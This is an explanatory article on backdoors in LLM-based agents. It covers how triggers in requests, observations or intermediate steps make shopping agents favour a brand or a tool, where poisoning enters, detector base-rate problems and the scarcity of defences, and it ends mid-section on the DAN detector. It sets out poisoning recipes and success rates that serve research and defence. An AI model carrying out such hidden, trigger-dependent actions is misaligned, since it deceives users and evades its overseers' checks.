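# Backdoors in AI agents for finance, healthcare and shopping: why they are little studied and what a defence must do

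## What an agent backdoor is and how it is measured

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools to search a shop, query a database, send an email or move money. It uses the results to choose its next step. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the agent do something an attacker chose, such as leaking a customer's data, when a certain cue appears. Until then, the agent works normally. Researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers and later in language models. In February 2024, Yang, Bi and colleagues extended the idea to agents in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. Developers were by then building agents for finance, healthcare and shopping, and Yang and colleagues called the safety of these agents "under-explored".

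### The agent loop

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for black sneakers in size 42 for under $80. The model first writes a thought, which is a line of reasoning (it should search the shop). Then it takes an action, the search. The shop's website returns a page of results, which is the observation. The model reads the page, writes another thought (the third pair fits the budget) and takes another action (open that product's page). This cycle repeats until the agent has bought the shoes and reported back. The full record, from the request to the final answer, is a trace.

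Yang and colleagues write the loop as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\; ta_{<i},\; o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

Here $q$ is the request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action of step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that follows, and $O$ is the environment, here the shop's website. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers learned in training, and $\pi_\theta$ is the set of probabilities that a model with those parameters gives to each possible next thought and action. At every step the model draws its next thought and action from a distribution that depends on the request and everything that has happened since.

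In the formula, anything to the right of the bar can contain the cue, including the shopper's own words or a web page that the agent opens at step six. The harm can also happen at any step. A chatbot with a backdoor produces bad text, whereas an agent with one can send the shopper's address to a stranger partway through the task and still order the right shoes.

### Backdoors, injected instructions and plain mistakes

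The cue that sets a backdoor off is its trigger, and what the agent then does for the attacker is the malicious action. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe a backdoored agent as a switch between two ways of behaving. If $c$ is everything the agent has in view at a given step, the switch is

$$\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{malicious}}(\cdot \mid c) & \text{if } c \text{ contains the trigger,}\\ \pi^{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

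The attacker needs the attack to work reliably when the trigger is present (the upper line) and the agent to behave like an untouched one when it is absent (the lower line). Someone who tests the agent without knowing the trigger sees only the behaviour in the lower line.

In the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) state that a trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment", since a backdoor that activated often would draw attention. That requirement suits an attacker who supplies the trigger in person. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's trigger can instead be an ordinary phrase, such as a wish to buy sneakers. Customers then activate the backdoor unknowingly, and the attacker benefits from all of them. If the malicious action is subtle enough, such as choosing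 a slightly worse pair of shoes, it may go unnoticed even when triggered often.

Prompt injection can produce the same theft. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and cannot reliably separate them. The attacker does not change the model, so the instruction normally disappears once the agent finishes the task and its working context is cleared. A backdoor persists in the model's parameters or in something the agent stores and reloads. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats an implant as durable if clearing the current context does not remove it.

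Some of the literature treats backdoors and indirect prompt injection as the same thing. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), for example, describes backdoor attacks on agents as "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". The difference matters to anyone building a defence. An injected instruction has to be present as text when the attack happens, so a filter can look for it. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary word, such as "sneakers" in a shopping request, which no filter could sensibly remove. In a preliminary test for *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no added defence carried out none of the attackers' goals on a subset of AgentDojo, a standard injection benchmark. Such a result does not show that a model is safe from backdoors, because a backdoor is planted earlier and does not need a persuasive instruction at the time of the attack.

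However, an injected instruction becomes a backdoor when the agent saves it, for example by summarising the poisoned page into its long-term notes. Matsuoka describes two-stage attacks in which one text plants a conditional rule in the agent's stored state and a later, harmless-looking text activates it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) observes that injection studies have mostly looked at the current task, where this kind of attack would not show.

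A backdoor can also be confused with ordinary error, since agents sometimes buy the wrong shoes or delete the wrong files without an attacker's involvement. In a backdoored agent, the bad behaviour depends on the trigger, and that dependence comes from the poisoning (the harmful material an attacker planted). To show this, researchers must compare the poisoned agent's behaviour on tasks with the trigger to its behaviour on tasks without it, and to a clean agent's behaviour on tasks with the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons for command-line agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their clean models never issued the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, and their poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The effect of poisoning is harder to isolate when a normal agent might also take the malicious action.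 In one of the shopping tests by Yang and colleagues, the backdoor made the agent buy a particular brand whenever that brand appeared in the search results, but two clean agents also bought it in 9% and 7% of the tasks. If a backdoored agent scored 17% on such a test, the poisoning would account for only eight to ten percentage points.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Attackers can plant a backdoor as early as pretraining, when a model first learns from text. Developers gather this text from the public web in enormous quantities, and anyone can publish there. Vassilev and colleagues note that some training sets circulate as lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a lapsed address controls what later downloaders find there. An attacker at this stage knows little about the eventual agent, and the poisoned text's effect must survive all later training, which Hu and colleagues showed is possible.

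Most developers never do this first training. They download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, alter and pass on, and the backdoor may already be in it. The original developer could have planted it, but Matsuoka lists others who could have too: people who trained the model further, merged it with another, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, or published an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model's behaviour).

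The developer then fine-tunes the model on traces of successful tasks to make it a good agent. Some developers get these traces from outside suppliers. Others have a stronger "teacher" agent collect them by working on live websites and tools. Boisvert and colleagues show an attack on each source. A dishonest supplier can include traces that pair a trigger with a malicious action. An attacker can also plant an instruction on a web page that the teacher agent visits. If the teacher follows the instruction, the developer then trains the new agent on the resulting trace. This second attack needs no access to the training data.

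An attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent's memory without changing the model. Many agents keep notes on past tasks or look up documents in a knowledge base, then add what they find to the context. A poisoned entry has no effect until a request causes the agent to retrieve it. It can then spread by influencing what the agent writes. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) gives the example of a poisoned memory that alters the agent's later planning.

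Finally, there is the workspace, meaning the files and add-ons around the model: start-up instructions, settings, plugins, and "skills", which are packaged instructions for a kind of task. In *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, the question about a workspace is whether untrusted content can become "future control content", meaning material the agent will later treat as instructions. Shared collections of add-ons make the problem larger. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), one malicious entry can reach every agent that installs community skills automatically. The usual integrity check confirms only that a file is the one its publisher uploaded, so it does not catch a file that was already malicious when published.

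How to remove a backdoor depends on where it is stored. Poisoned pretraining text, base models and fine-tuning traces all put the backdoor in the model's parameters, so wiping the agent's memory does not remove it. If the backdoor is a rule stored in memory or in a skill, it will still be there after the owner replaces the model with a clean one.

### Attack success and detection rates

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent takes the malicious action. When researchers test a detector, they count only the malicious actions it misses. Researchers usually report this rate beside the task success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes properly. An attacker wants both rates to be high, because a drop in ordinary performance might prompt someone to investigate.

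Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies define success differently. Boisvert and colleagues count a task as a success if the agent sends data to the attacker's address. For their main figures, Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and count it as a success if any run contains the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is a fair argument, but counting this way can greatly raise the success rate. A command that appears in 2% of independent runs will appear at least once in 32 runs about 48% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{32}$).

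Evaluating a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of malicious cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither is enough alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Boisvert and colleagues found nearly this result with a method that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks.

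### Why a good detector can fail when attacks are rare

Much less extreme figures can be just as useless in practice. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 harmless tasks and 100 malicious ones in a month, and the company's detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 99 of the malicious tasks and 5,000 of the harmless ones. The security staff then have 5,099 alerts to go through, and about one in fifty is real.

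The share of alerts that are real is the detector's precision. If $r$ is the share of all tasks that are malicious, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r \cdot \text{TPR}}{r \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-r)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

When $r$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching the one missed attack would add only one real alert. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave 100 false alerts alongside the 99 real ones, which the staff could handle.

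Computer security researchers have known this for a long time. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network with two break-ins a day among a million log records. Even a system that detected every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

Researchers have been slow to account for low attack rates when evaluating agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Their experiments concern prompt injection, but the same arithmetic applies to backdoors. With attacks in 2% of sessions, one of their detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true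 one. That detector flagged about 12% of plain harmless cases and 39% of those that were hard to tell from attacks, so a false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless cases. Detectors that read the full text of each trace did far better, but mostly by picking up quirks in how the benchmark's makers had generated it, and they did no better than guessing on a second benchmark. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which is about hidden intentions in language models and so closer to backdoors, also reports that precision falls sharply when only 5% of cases contain hidden intentions.

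False positives are a bigger problem for agents because agents take many steps. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that a detector which screens every tool output has to be judged at a very low false positive rate, and gives results at 1%. Even at that rate, a harmless task with 20 observations has about an 18% chance of at least one false alert, assuming the errors are independent.

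For backdoors, $r$ is also the share of agents that carry one multiplied by the share of those agents' tasks that contain the trigger. If one agent in 1,000 has a backdoor, and its trigger appears in one task in 100 and always works, then one task in 100,000 is malicious, and the invented detector would raise roughly 5,000 false alerts for each real one. An everyday trigger such as "sneakers" appears in more tasks, so it harms more customers, but a larger share of the alerts are real.

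## Why these agents have been studied so little

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues called agent safety as a whole "under-explored". That is no longer true of agent security in general, which had more than a dozen surveys by 2026, but it is still true of some parts of the subject. Researchers have found many ways to plant a backdoor in an agent but few ways to defend against one, and they have tested shopping agents more often than agents in finance or healthcare.

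### What existed in February 2024

Backdoor research was already several years old. The first attacks on image classifiers date from 2017, and researchers had since planted backdoors in text classifiers, in chatbots and in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward).

Agents built on language models had received much less attention by early 2024, so "under-explored" was a fair description. Yang and colleagues cite one study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and a few papers on backdoors that appeared at about the same time as their own. Those papers put the trigger in the user's request, as earlier work on chatbots had done. Yang and colleagues also studied triggers in what the agent reads and harm in its middle steps. Most other agent research at the time aimed to improve capabilities such as planning and tool use.

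### Many attacks, few defences

Agent security has since become a busy field. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 274 papers. In *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues compare eleven earlier surveys, all from 2024 and 2025, but still write that research on agent security "remains limited" relative to work on standalone language models. The comparison with standalone models is reasonable, although survey writers have some incentive to describe their subject as neglected.

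Attacks account for most of the growth. For *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Kexin Chu sorted 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026. Of these, 64 describe attacks and 18 defences. The exact counts are unreliable, because Chu did the sorting alone and elsewhere gives the number of defence papers as 15. With either number, there are about four attack papers for each defence paper.

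The imbalance is worse for backdoors. Chu also sorted the papers into a grid by which part of the agent an attack targets and how long the attack takes to do harm. A backdoor in a model's parameters belongs in the square for dormant or slow attacks on the underlying model. That square grew from two papers to six when Chu extended the search to April 2026, and no defence in the survey covers it.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, June 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Its table of attacks lists eight works on backdoors and poisoning, but it describes dedicated defences for agents as "comparatively scarce" and names only two attempts. In one, the researchers who developed the BadAgent attack fine-tuned their own backdoored agent on clean data, which helped little. The other is a method from *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li and Liang, 2025)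 that checks whether an agent's actions match its thoughts and the user's request. The paper by Xu and colleagues draws mainly on literature from 2022 to 2025, and its list is incomplete. Other researchers have, for example, retrained banking and office agents to remove an unknown backdoor, but there are still few defences given how many ways a backdoor can enter an agent.

Backdoor defence as a whole has received more attention. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate such defences, the first countermeasures appeared in 2018 and the number of papers began to rise notably in 2021. Researchers had been developing more and more defences for other kinds of model for about three years when Yang and colleagues turned to agents.

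Defences have probably been studied less than attacks partly because they are harder to demonstrate. An attack paper needs to show that one agent fails under one set of conditions. A defence paper has to show that a method stops attacks its designers did not choose, on agents they did not train, without flagging too many harmless tasks. This explanation is an inference, and it would apply to most areas of computer security. It does not explain why backdoors have been studied less than other threats to agents.

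### What the agents can touch

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Developers advertise seven of them for operating websites and apps, including filling in forms, ordering goods and making bookings. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once the user has given it a task. Four products ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

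Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. On eight of these, agents can connect to customer databases and update records. On some platforms, agents start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without human involvement. HubSpot, which makes one of the platforms, lists compliance with HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. This suggests HubSpot expects some customers to handle health data, but does not show what any agent does in a clinic.

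The index by Staufer and colleagues covers general-purpose products. It leaves out agents built for a single field and agents that companies use only internally. A bank's own fraud-checking agent or a hospital's records assistant would be excluded on both counts. Much less public information is therefore available about what specialised agents in finance and healthcare are allowed to access than about shopping agents.

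### Which of the three fields researchers have tested

Shopping agents have been studied more than finance or healthcare agents. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to favour one brand in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents on retail customer service and web tasks. In *BackdoorAgent*'s web tasks, a successful attack can make the agent buy the wrong item while appearing to complete the job.

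Agents in healthcare and finance have been studied much less. Researchers have poisoned the memory of an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and others have used simulated banking tasks to test whether retraining removes a backdoor. Very few published backdoor tests appear to cover agents that trade securities, assess loans or order treatment.

Finance appears in the literature as an illustration. Chu describes an imaginary financial adviser with a backdoor that passes its tests and then, once in use, nudges clients towards particular securities. No single recommendation looks badly wrong, and the harm builds up over thousands of conversations. The scenario is plausible, but nobody ran it as an experiment. Xu and colleagues take another example from a study called AdvWeb, but it involves prompt injection rather than a backdoor. Hidden text on a web page makes an agent buy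 shares in Nvidia instead of Microsoft.

The figures in *BackdoorAgent* suggest that results do not carry over from one kind of task to another, which makes this uneven coverage more of a problem. Its benchmark has four applications, none of them financial or clinical: answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving. One of the attacks, AgentPoison, plants harmful entries in an agent's memory. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model throughout, it succeeded in 98% of triggered coding tasks, 93% of driving tasks and 49% of question-answering tasks, but only 9% of web tasks.

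The choice of model can matter just as much. BadChain, an attack on an agent's planning, succeeded in 97% of the web tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none with GPT-4o mini. A hospital could infer little about its own agent from a test on a shopping agent, or even on another hospital's agent that uses a different model.

### Reasons for the gap

The best-supported reason for the shortage of defences is that most existing tools do not suit agents. Yang and colleagues note that defences against backdoors in text models mainly protect classifiers, which read one input and return one label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An agent produces a long series of thoughts and actions, and the defender does not know at which step the attack will come.

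Yang and colleagues tested an established defence called DAN on their shopping agents. DAN measures how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on clean examples, and flags an example when the distance is too large. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of clean examples, DAN missed between 83% and 100% of the poisoned ones. It did badly even when they gave it the step at which the trigger appeared, which a real defender would not know. They attribute the failure to the length of the agent's thoughts, since the attacker's target is a short phrase inside a long passage of ordinary reasoning.

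Defences for document retrieval have a similar problem. The RobustRAG method has a model consider several retrieved documents and take a vote, so that one poisoned document cannot decide the answer. Its designers warn, according to Xu and colleagues, that an attacker may be able to poison every entry an agent retrieves, in which case the vote would return the attacker's answer. In both cases, researchers could not protect agents simply by reusing defences that had worked elsewhere.

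Access probably explains much of the difference between the three fields, though the evidence is indirect. WebShop is public, and the agent dataset Yang and colleagues used already contained about 350 training traces for it. Hospitals cannot publish patient records as freely, and banks have good reason not to let outsiders experiment on live accounts. Commercial agents are also difficult to study. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products they studied are entirely closed-source and that nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An outside researcher can send such a product requests but cannot choose its model's pretraining data or examine the model's parameters. Privacy cannot be the whole explanation, however, because researchers could run many useful tests on invented patients and accounts.

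Limited computing power constrained research on agent backdoors in 2024. For their tests on tool use, Yang and colleagues started with a public dataset of about 120,000 training traces, which was too large for their computers, so they kept about 4,000 from five categories of tool. Studies of this kind need a lot of computing because researchers must train a separate model for each amount of poisoned data they want to compare, then run each model through many multi-step tasks. By January 2026, *BackdoorAgent* could run six attacks on several commercial models without retraining them, by tampering with the planning, memory or tools around them. Backdoors in a model's parameters still require training, so the computing needed may continue to discourage research on them.

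Agent developers also disclose little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Some developers may test for backdoors privately, but customers cannot tell. Thin disclosure is a weak explanation for the research gap, though, because researchers have studied prompt injection a great deal despite the same lack of disclosure.

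The lack of a standard test is a stronger explanation. *BackdoorAgent* describes earlier evaluations as isolated from one another, with different agents, assumptions about the attacker and scoring methods. A team with a new defence had no agreed set of attacks to try it on. Chu examined ten benchmarks for agent security and found that none covered harm delayed until a later session or set off by a trigger. That finding is too sweeping, because *BackdoorAgent* does test triggers and appeared three months before Chu's search ended. But *BackdoorAgent* is a newly proposed benchmark, not yet a standard, and it leaves out finance and healthcare.

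Even research on benchmarks tends to pass over backdoors. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audits how well existing benchmarks cover known attacks on language models. It identifies 414 types of attack on the training phase, where many backdoors enter, but excludes them from the analysis, so it gives no figure for how well benchmarks cover them.

### The case for putting prompt injection first

Much of the available effort has gone into prompt injection. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, most defences for agents target it, and poisoning receives less attention. This is partly a sensible response to the threat, because injection needs no access to the model or its training. An attacker who wants a backdoor must get poisoned material into something the agent learns from or stores, hope it survives later training or editing, and then wait for the trigger.

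Real incidents also suggest that prompt injection is a more pressing problem than backdoors for a company that runs a browser agent on a commercial model. Staufer and colleagues found known security incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 products they studied. These cluster in browser agents and relate to prompt injection. Security researchers found, for instance, that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands.

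However, the incident record is a poor guide to how common backdoors are, because it contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and a subtle backdoor may escape notice even after customers trigger it. Many products also depend on just three families of models. An outsider would find it hard to poison one of those models, but a backdoor that got through could reach a large share of the market at once. Companies that download an open-weight model or buy training traces from a supplier give attackers easier ways in, so the case for putting injection first is weaker for them.

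The two threats also overlap. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor by putting an instruction on a web page that a teacher agent visited. A filter that removes hidden instructions from web pages would protect the teacher agent and might prevent that backdoor, but it would do nothing about a backdoor that was already in the model when the company downloaded it.

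## A shopping agent trained to favour one brand

In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in the model's parameters, where no filter on web pages could reach them. Most of the tests took place in WebShop, the simulated online shop, where the backdoored agent bought Adidas sneakers when it should have looked for the best match. The agent ran on LLaMA2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023 that is far weaker than those inside agents in late 2026, so the exact success rates are a poor guide to current products. The experiments remain useful because they set out three forms that an agent backdoor can take, and because later researchers have repeated the sneaker task on other models and with other defences.

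### Three ways to rig a purchase

Yang and colleagues use the example of a shopper who wants black sneakers in size 10 for under $170 to explain the forms a backdoor can take. A clean agent searches for exactly that, finds a Puma pair and an Adidas pair among the results, and buys the Puma pair because it fits the request best.

In the first form, the trigger is in the request. The word "sneakers" makes the agent add "Adidas" to its first search. The shop then returns only Adidas shoes, so the agent chooses among those and the Puma pair never appears in the trace.

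In the second form, the trigger is in an observation. The agent searches normally and gets the same mixed results as a clean agent. When they include an Adidas pair, it buys that pair without considering whether another would suit the shopper better.

The third form changes an intermediate step and leaves the final result correct. The agent searches eBay instead of Amazon, as the attacker intended, but still buys the Puma pair.

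In the notation of the agent loop, a clean trace consists of the request $q$ and the thoughts and actions $ta_1$ to $ta_N$. If a hat marks a request that contains the trigger or a step that the attacker has changed, the poisoned traces are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{trigger in the request:}\quad & (\hat q,\; ta_1,\dots,ta_j,\;\widehat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\widehat{ta}_N), \quad j \ge 0,\\
\text{trigger in an observation:}\quad & (q,\; ta_1,\dots,ta_j,\;\widehat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\widehat{ta}_N), \quad j \ge 1,\\
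\text{changed intermediate step:}\quad & (q,\;\widehat{ta}_1,\dots,\widehat{ta}_{N-1},\; ta_N).
\end{aligned}$$

If the trigger is in the request, the agent can misbehave from its first step ($j = 0$). If the trigger is in an observation, at least one normal step must come first, because the agent has to act before it receives an observation. In the last line, the final answer, $ta_N$, has no hat. All three lines omit the observations because the attacker cannot write what the shop returns.

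A defender would have to look in a different place for each form of the backdoor. With a request trigger, the first search contains a brand that the shopper never mentioned. With an observation trigger, the searches are normal and only the choice of product is biased. If the backdoor affects only an intermediate step, the purchase is correct, so checking purchases would not reveal the backdoor.

### Training and testing the agents

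Yang and colleagues started from AgentInstruct, a public dataset of 1,866 training traces for six kinds of agent task. WebShop purchases account for 351 of the traces. The researchers added between 5 and 50 poisoned shopping traces and trained a separate model for each number. Fifty poisoned traces made up 12.5% of the shopping traces but only 2.6% of the whole dataset. They fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the thoughts and actions in every trace, clean or poisoned.

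For each trigger position, the researchers tested the agents on 100 requests for sneakers and counted an attack as successful when the agent's thoughts and actions showed the planted behaviour. They also tested the agents on 200 shopping requests for other products and on the five other kinds of task.

Two clean agents served as comparisons. One learned from the original dataset alone, and the other also learned from 50 clean traces for the same requests as the poisoned ones. The second is the fairer comparison because it had as much extra practice buying sneakers as the most heavily poisoned agents.

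The table gives the results on the sneaker requests. "Reward" measures how well the purchase matched the request, from 0 to 100. "Completed" is the share of requests that the agent completed, which Yang and colleagues call the pass rate.

| Traces added to the training data | Request trigger: success | Reward | Completed | Observation trigger: success | Reward | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
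| None | 0% | 65.4 | 86% | 9% | 64.5 | 86% |
| 50 clean | 0% | 61.8 | 84% | 7% | 54.8 | 86% |
| 5 poisoned | 37% | 49.7 | 81% | 17% | 45.2 | 82% |
| 10 poisoned | 51% | 64.2 | 91% | 48% | 49.8 | 94% |
| 20 poisoned | 73% | 56.9 | 89% | 49% | 48.4 | 92% |
| 30 poisoned | 83% | 46.6 | 79% | 50% | 44.9 | 91% |
| 40 poisoned | 100% | 56.5 | 90% | 78% | 38.6 | 89% |
| 50 poisoned | 100% | 48.3 | 94% | 78% | 40.0 | 89% |

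### How often the backdoor worked

When the trigger was in the request, the backdoor worked in 37% of the sneaker tasks with five poisoned traces and in all of them with 40. The observation trigger was harder to teach and reached 78%, compared with 9% and 7% for the clean agents. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent having to notice a brand name in what the shop returns and respond to it.

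The clean agents probably bought Adidas sneakers less often than they would in a real shop, because Yang and colleagues chose test requests for which the search results included Adidas sneakers but a clean agent would pass over them. Without that selection, the gap between the clean and backdoored agents would presumably be smaller.

The backdoor rarely affected requests for other products. On the 200 such requests, agents with the request trigger bought Adidas once or twice (0.5% or 1%), while the clean agents never did. All of those purchases were for shoes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model represents "shoes" and "sneakers" in similar ways, so "shoes" sometimes triggered the backdoor. These mistaken purchases could help a tester find the backdoor, but one or two in 200 would be easy to overlook.

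The backdoor also kept working when Yang and colleagues mixed about 3,800 ordinary chat conversations into the training data, which reduced the 50 poisoned traces to 0.9% of the dataset. The request trigger still worked 99% of the time, while the observation trigger's success rate fell from 78% to 64%. They conclude that a larger and more varied dataset barely affects the attack, but this is less true of the observation trigger.

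When the trigger was broadened to cover shirts, boots and clothing in general, success with 50 poisoned traces fell to 68% for requests and 61% for observations. Yang and colleagues think this happened because the original dataset already contained clean purchases of such items, which taught the agent the opposite behaviour. If so, clean examples weaken a backdoor when they involve the trigger, but thousands of unrelated conversations do little. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot easily choose the right examples.

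These results are not limited to older models. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the sneaker experiment on Qwen3-4B, a newer open-weight model. Their backdoor made the agent buy one particular $690 pair regardless of the size, colour or budget the shopper had given. They used two poisoned traces alongside 200 clean ones, and tried 750 random pairs of poisoned traces. Most pairs had no effect, and the average success rate was 8.5%, but one pair reached 84%. The most effective pair they found by deliberate selection reached 91%.

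The two experiments are not directly comparable because Muhamed and colleagues went through the training data 30 times and Yang and colleagues only three, which gave each poisoned trace more influence in the newer study. Even so, the spread between pairs makes the number of poisoned traces a poor measure of the danger. A company that tested its training process with one random pair would probably conclude that two poisoned traces are harmless. The same effect may explain why success with the observation trigger hardly changed between 10 and 30 poisoned traces and then jumped to 78%.

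### Completed orders and worse shoes

The poisoned agents still completed orders. The agent trained with 50 poisoned traces and a request trigger completed 94% of the sneaker requests, more than either clean agent, so a shop that monitored only completed orders would have seen an improvement.

The quality of the purchases usually fell. *WebShop* (2022) defines a reward that compares the product bought with the request. As *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) sets it out, the formula is

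$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{|U_{\text{att}} \cap Y_{\text{att}}| + |U_{\text{opt}} \cap Y_{\text{opt}}| + \mathbf{1}[y_{\text{price}} \le u_{\text{price}}]}{|U_{\text{att}}| + |U_{\text{opt}}| + 1}.$$

Here $U_{\text{att}}$ is the set of attributes the shopper asked for, such as "lightweight", and $U_{\text{opt}}$ is the set of options, such as size and colour. $Y_{\text{att}}$ and $Y_{\text{opt}}$ are the attributes and options of the product the agent bought. The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price $y_{\text{price}}$ is within the shopper's limit $u_{\text{price}}$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product.

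Suppose the shopper wants lightweight black sneakers in size 10 for under $170. The request has one attribute (lightweight), two options (colour and size) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A lightweight black pair in size 10 at $150 scores 4/4. A heavier black pair in size 10 at $180 matches only the colour and size, so it scores 2/4, even though the agent has completed the order. The figures in the table are average rewards multiplied by 100. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) counts a WebShop task as a success only if the reward is exactly 1. The pass rate of Yang and colleagues must be much looser, because an agent that matched 94% of requests perfectly would have an average reward of at least 94, not 48.

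The size of the fall in reward depends on which clean agent is used for comparison. With 50 poisoned traces and an observation trigger, the average reward was 40.0, which is 24 points below the agent trained on the original data but only 15 below the agent trained with 50 extra clean traces. Adding the clean traces alone lowered the reward by nearly 10 points, so the 24-point gap would exaggerate the effect of the poisoning. For the request trigger, the falls are 17 and 13 points.

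Yang and colleagues offer two reasons for the lower rewards. One is that an agent restricted to Adidas has fewer shoes to choose from and buys a worse match. The other is that it may find no suitable Adidas pair and click back and forth until it runs out of turns. The second reason cannot explain much of the drop for agents trained with 50 poisoned traces, since they completed more orders than the clean agents.

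However, reward is not a reliable warning sign. With a request trigger and 10 poisoned traces, the agent's reward was 64.2, higher than the second clean agent's, even though the backdoor worked in half of the tasks. In the experiment with added chat conversations, the reward on sneaker requests barely changed: 47.4 for the clean agent, 48.6 with the request trigger and 46.6 with the observation trigger. On requests for other products in that experiment, however, the poisoned agents' rewards were about 44, compared with 53 for the clean agent.

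The formula also does not compare the product with others on sale, and it treats every price under the limit alike. If a Puma pair at $130 and an Adidas pair at $165 both meet the whole request, both earn the full reward. A backdoor that favoured Adidas only in such cases would cost the shopper $35 and leave the reward unchanged.

### A correct translation from the attacker's tool

Yang and colleagues tested the backdoor that changes an intermediate step outside WebShop, on translation tasks from ToolBench, a dataset for training agents to use software tools. Three of its tools could translate, and the backdoor was meant to make the agent choose a particular one. They trained agents on data that included 80 translation traces, varying the share that used the attacker's tool from none to all, then gave each agent 100 translation requests and 100 other requests.

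As that share grew, the agents became more likely to call the attacker's tool, and they still completed about as many tasks as the clean agent. Yang and colleagues measured success in two ways. The stricter measure required the agent to use only the attacker's tool for the translation. The looser one required at least one call to that tool, because one call is enough to give the text to an eavesdropper.

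The clean agent in this test had seen no traces that used the attacker's tool, so it was unlikely to choose that tool. An agent trained on an even mixture of the three tools would have been a more natural comparison, and the increase would probably have looked smaller. The test still shows that a poisoned dataset can steer an agent's choice of tool without spoiling the result. The attack is a borderline case of a backdoor, because a company might train its agent to prefer one translation service for good reasons, and the trace would look the same. The preference is malicious here because an outsider chose it and gets the customer's text.

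### Why DAN missed almost every triggered task

Yang and colleagues tried a defence called DAN on the agents with 50 poisoned traces. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) had introduced DAN for text classifiers, and four of that paper's five authors also worked on the agent study.

DAN looks for unusual activity inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The defender first runs clean examples through the model and records where their representations lie. For a new input $x$, DAN then computes a distance at each layer $i$ and combines the distances into one score:

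$$M_i(x) = \min_j\,\bigl(f_i(x)-c_i^{\,j}\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\bigl(f_i(x)-c_i^{\,j}\bigr), \qquad S(x) = \max_i \frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

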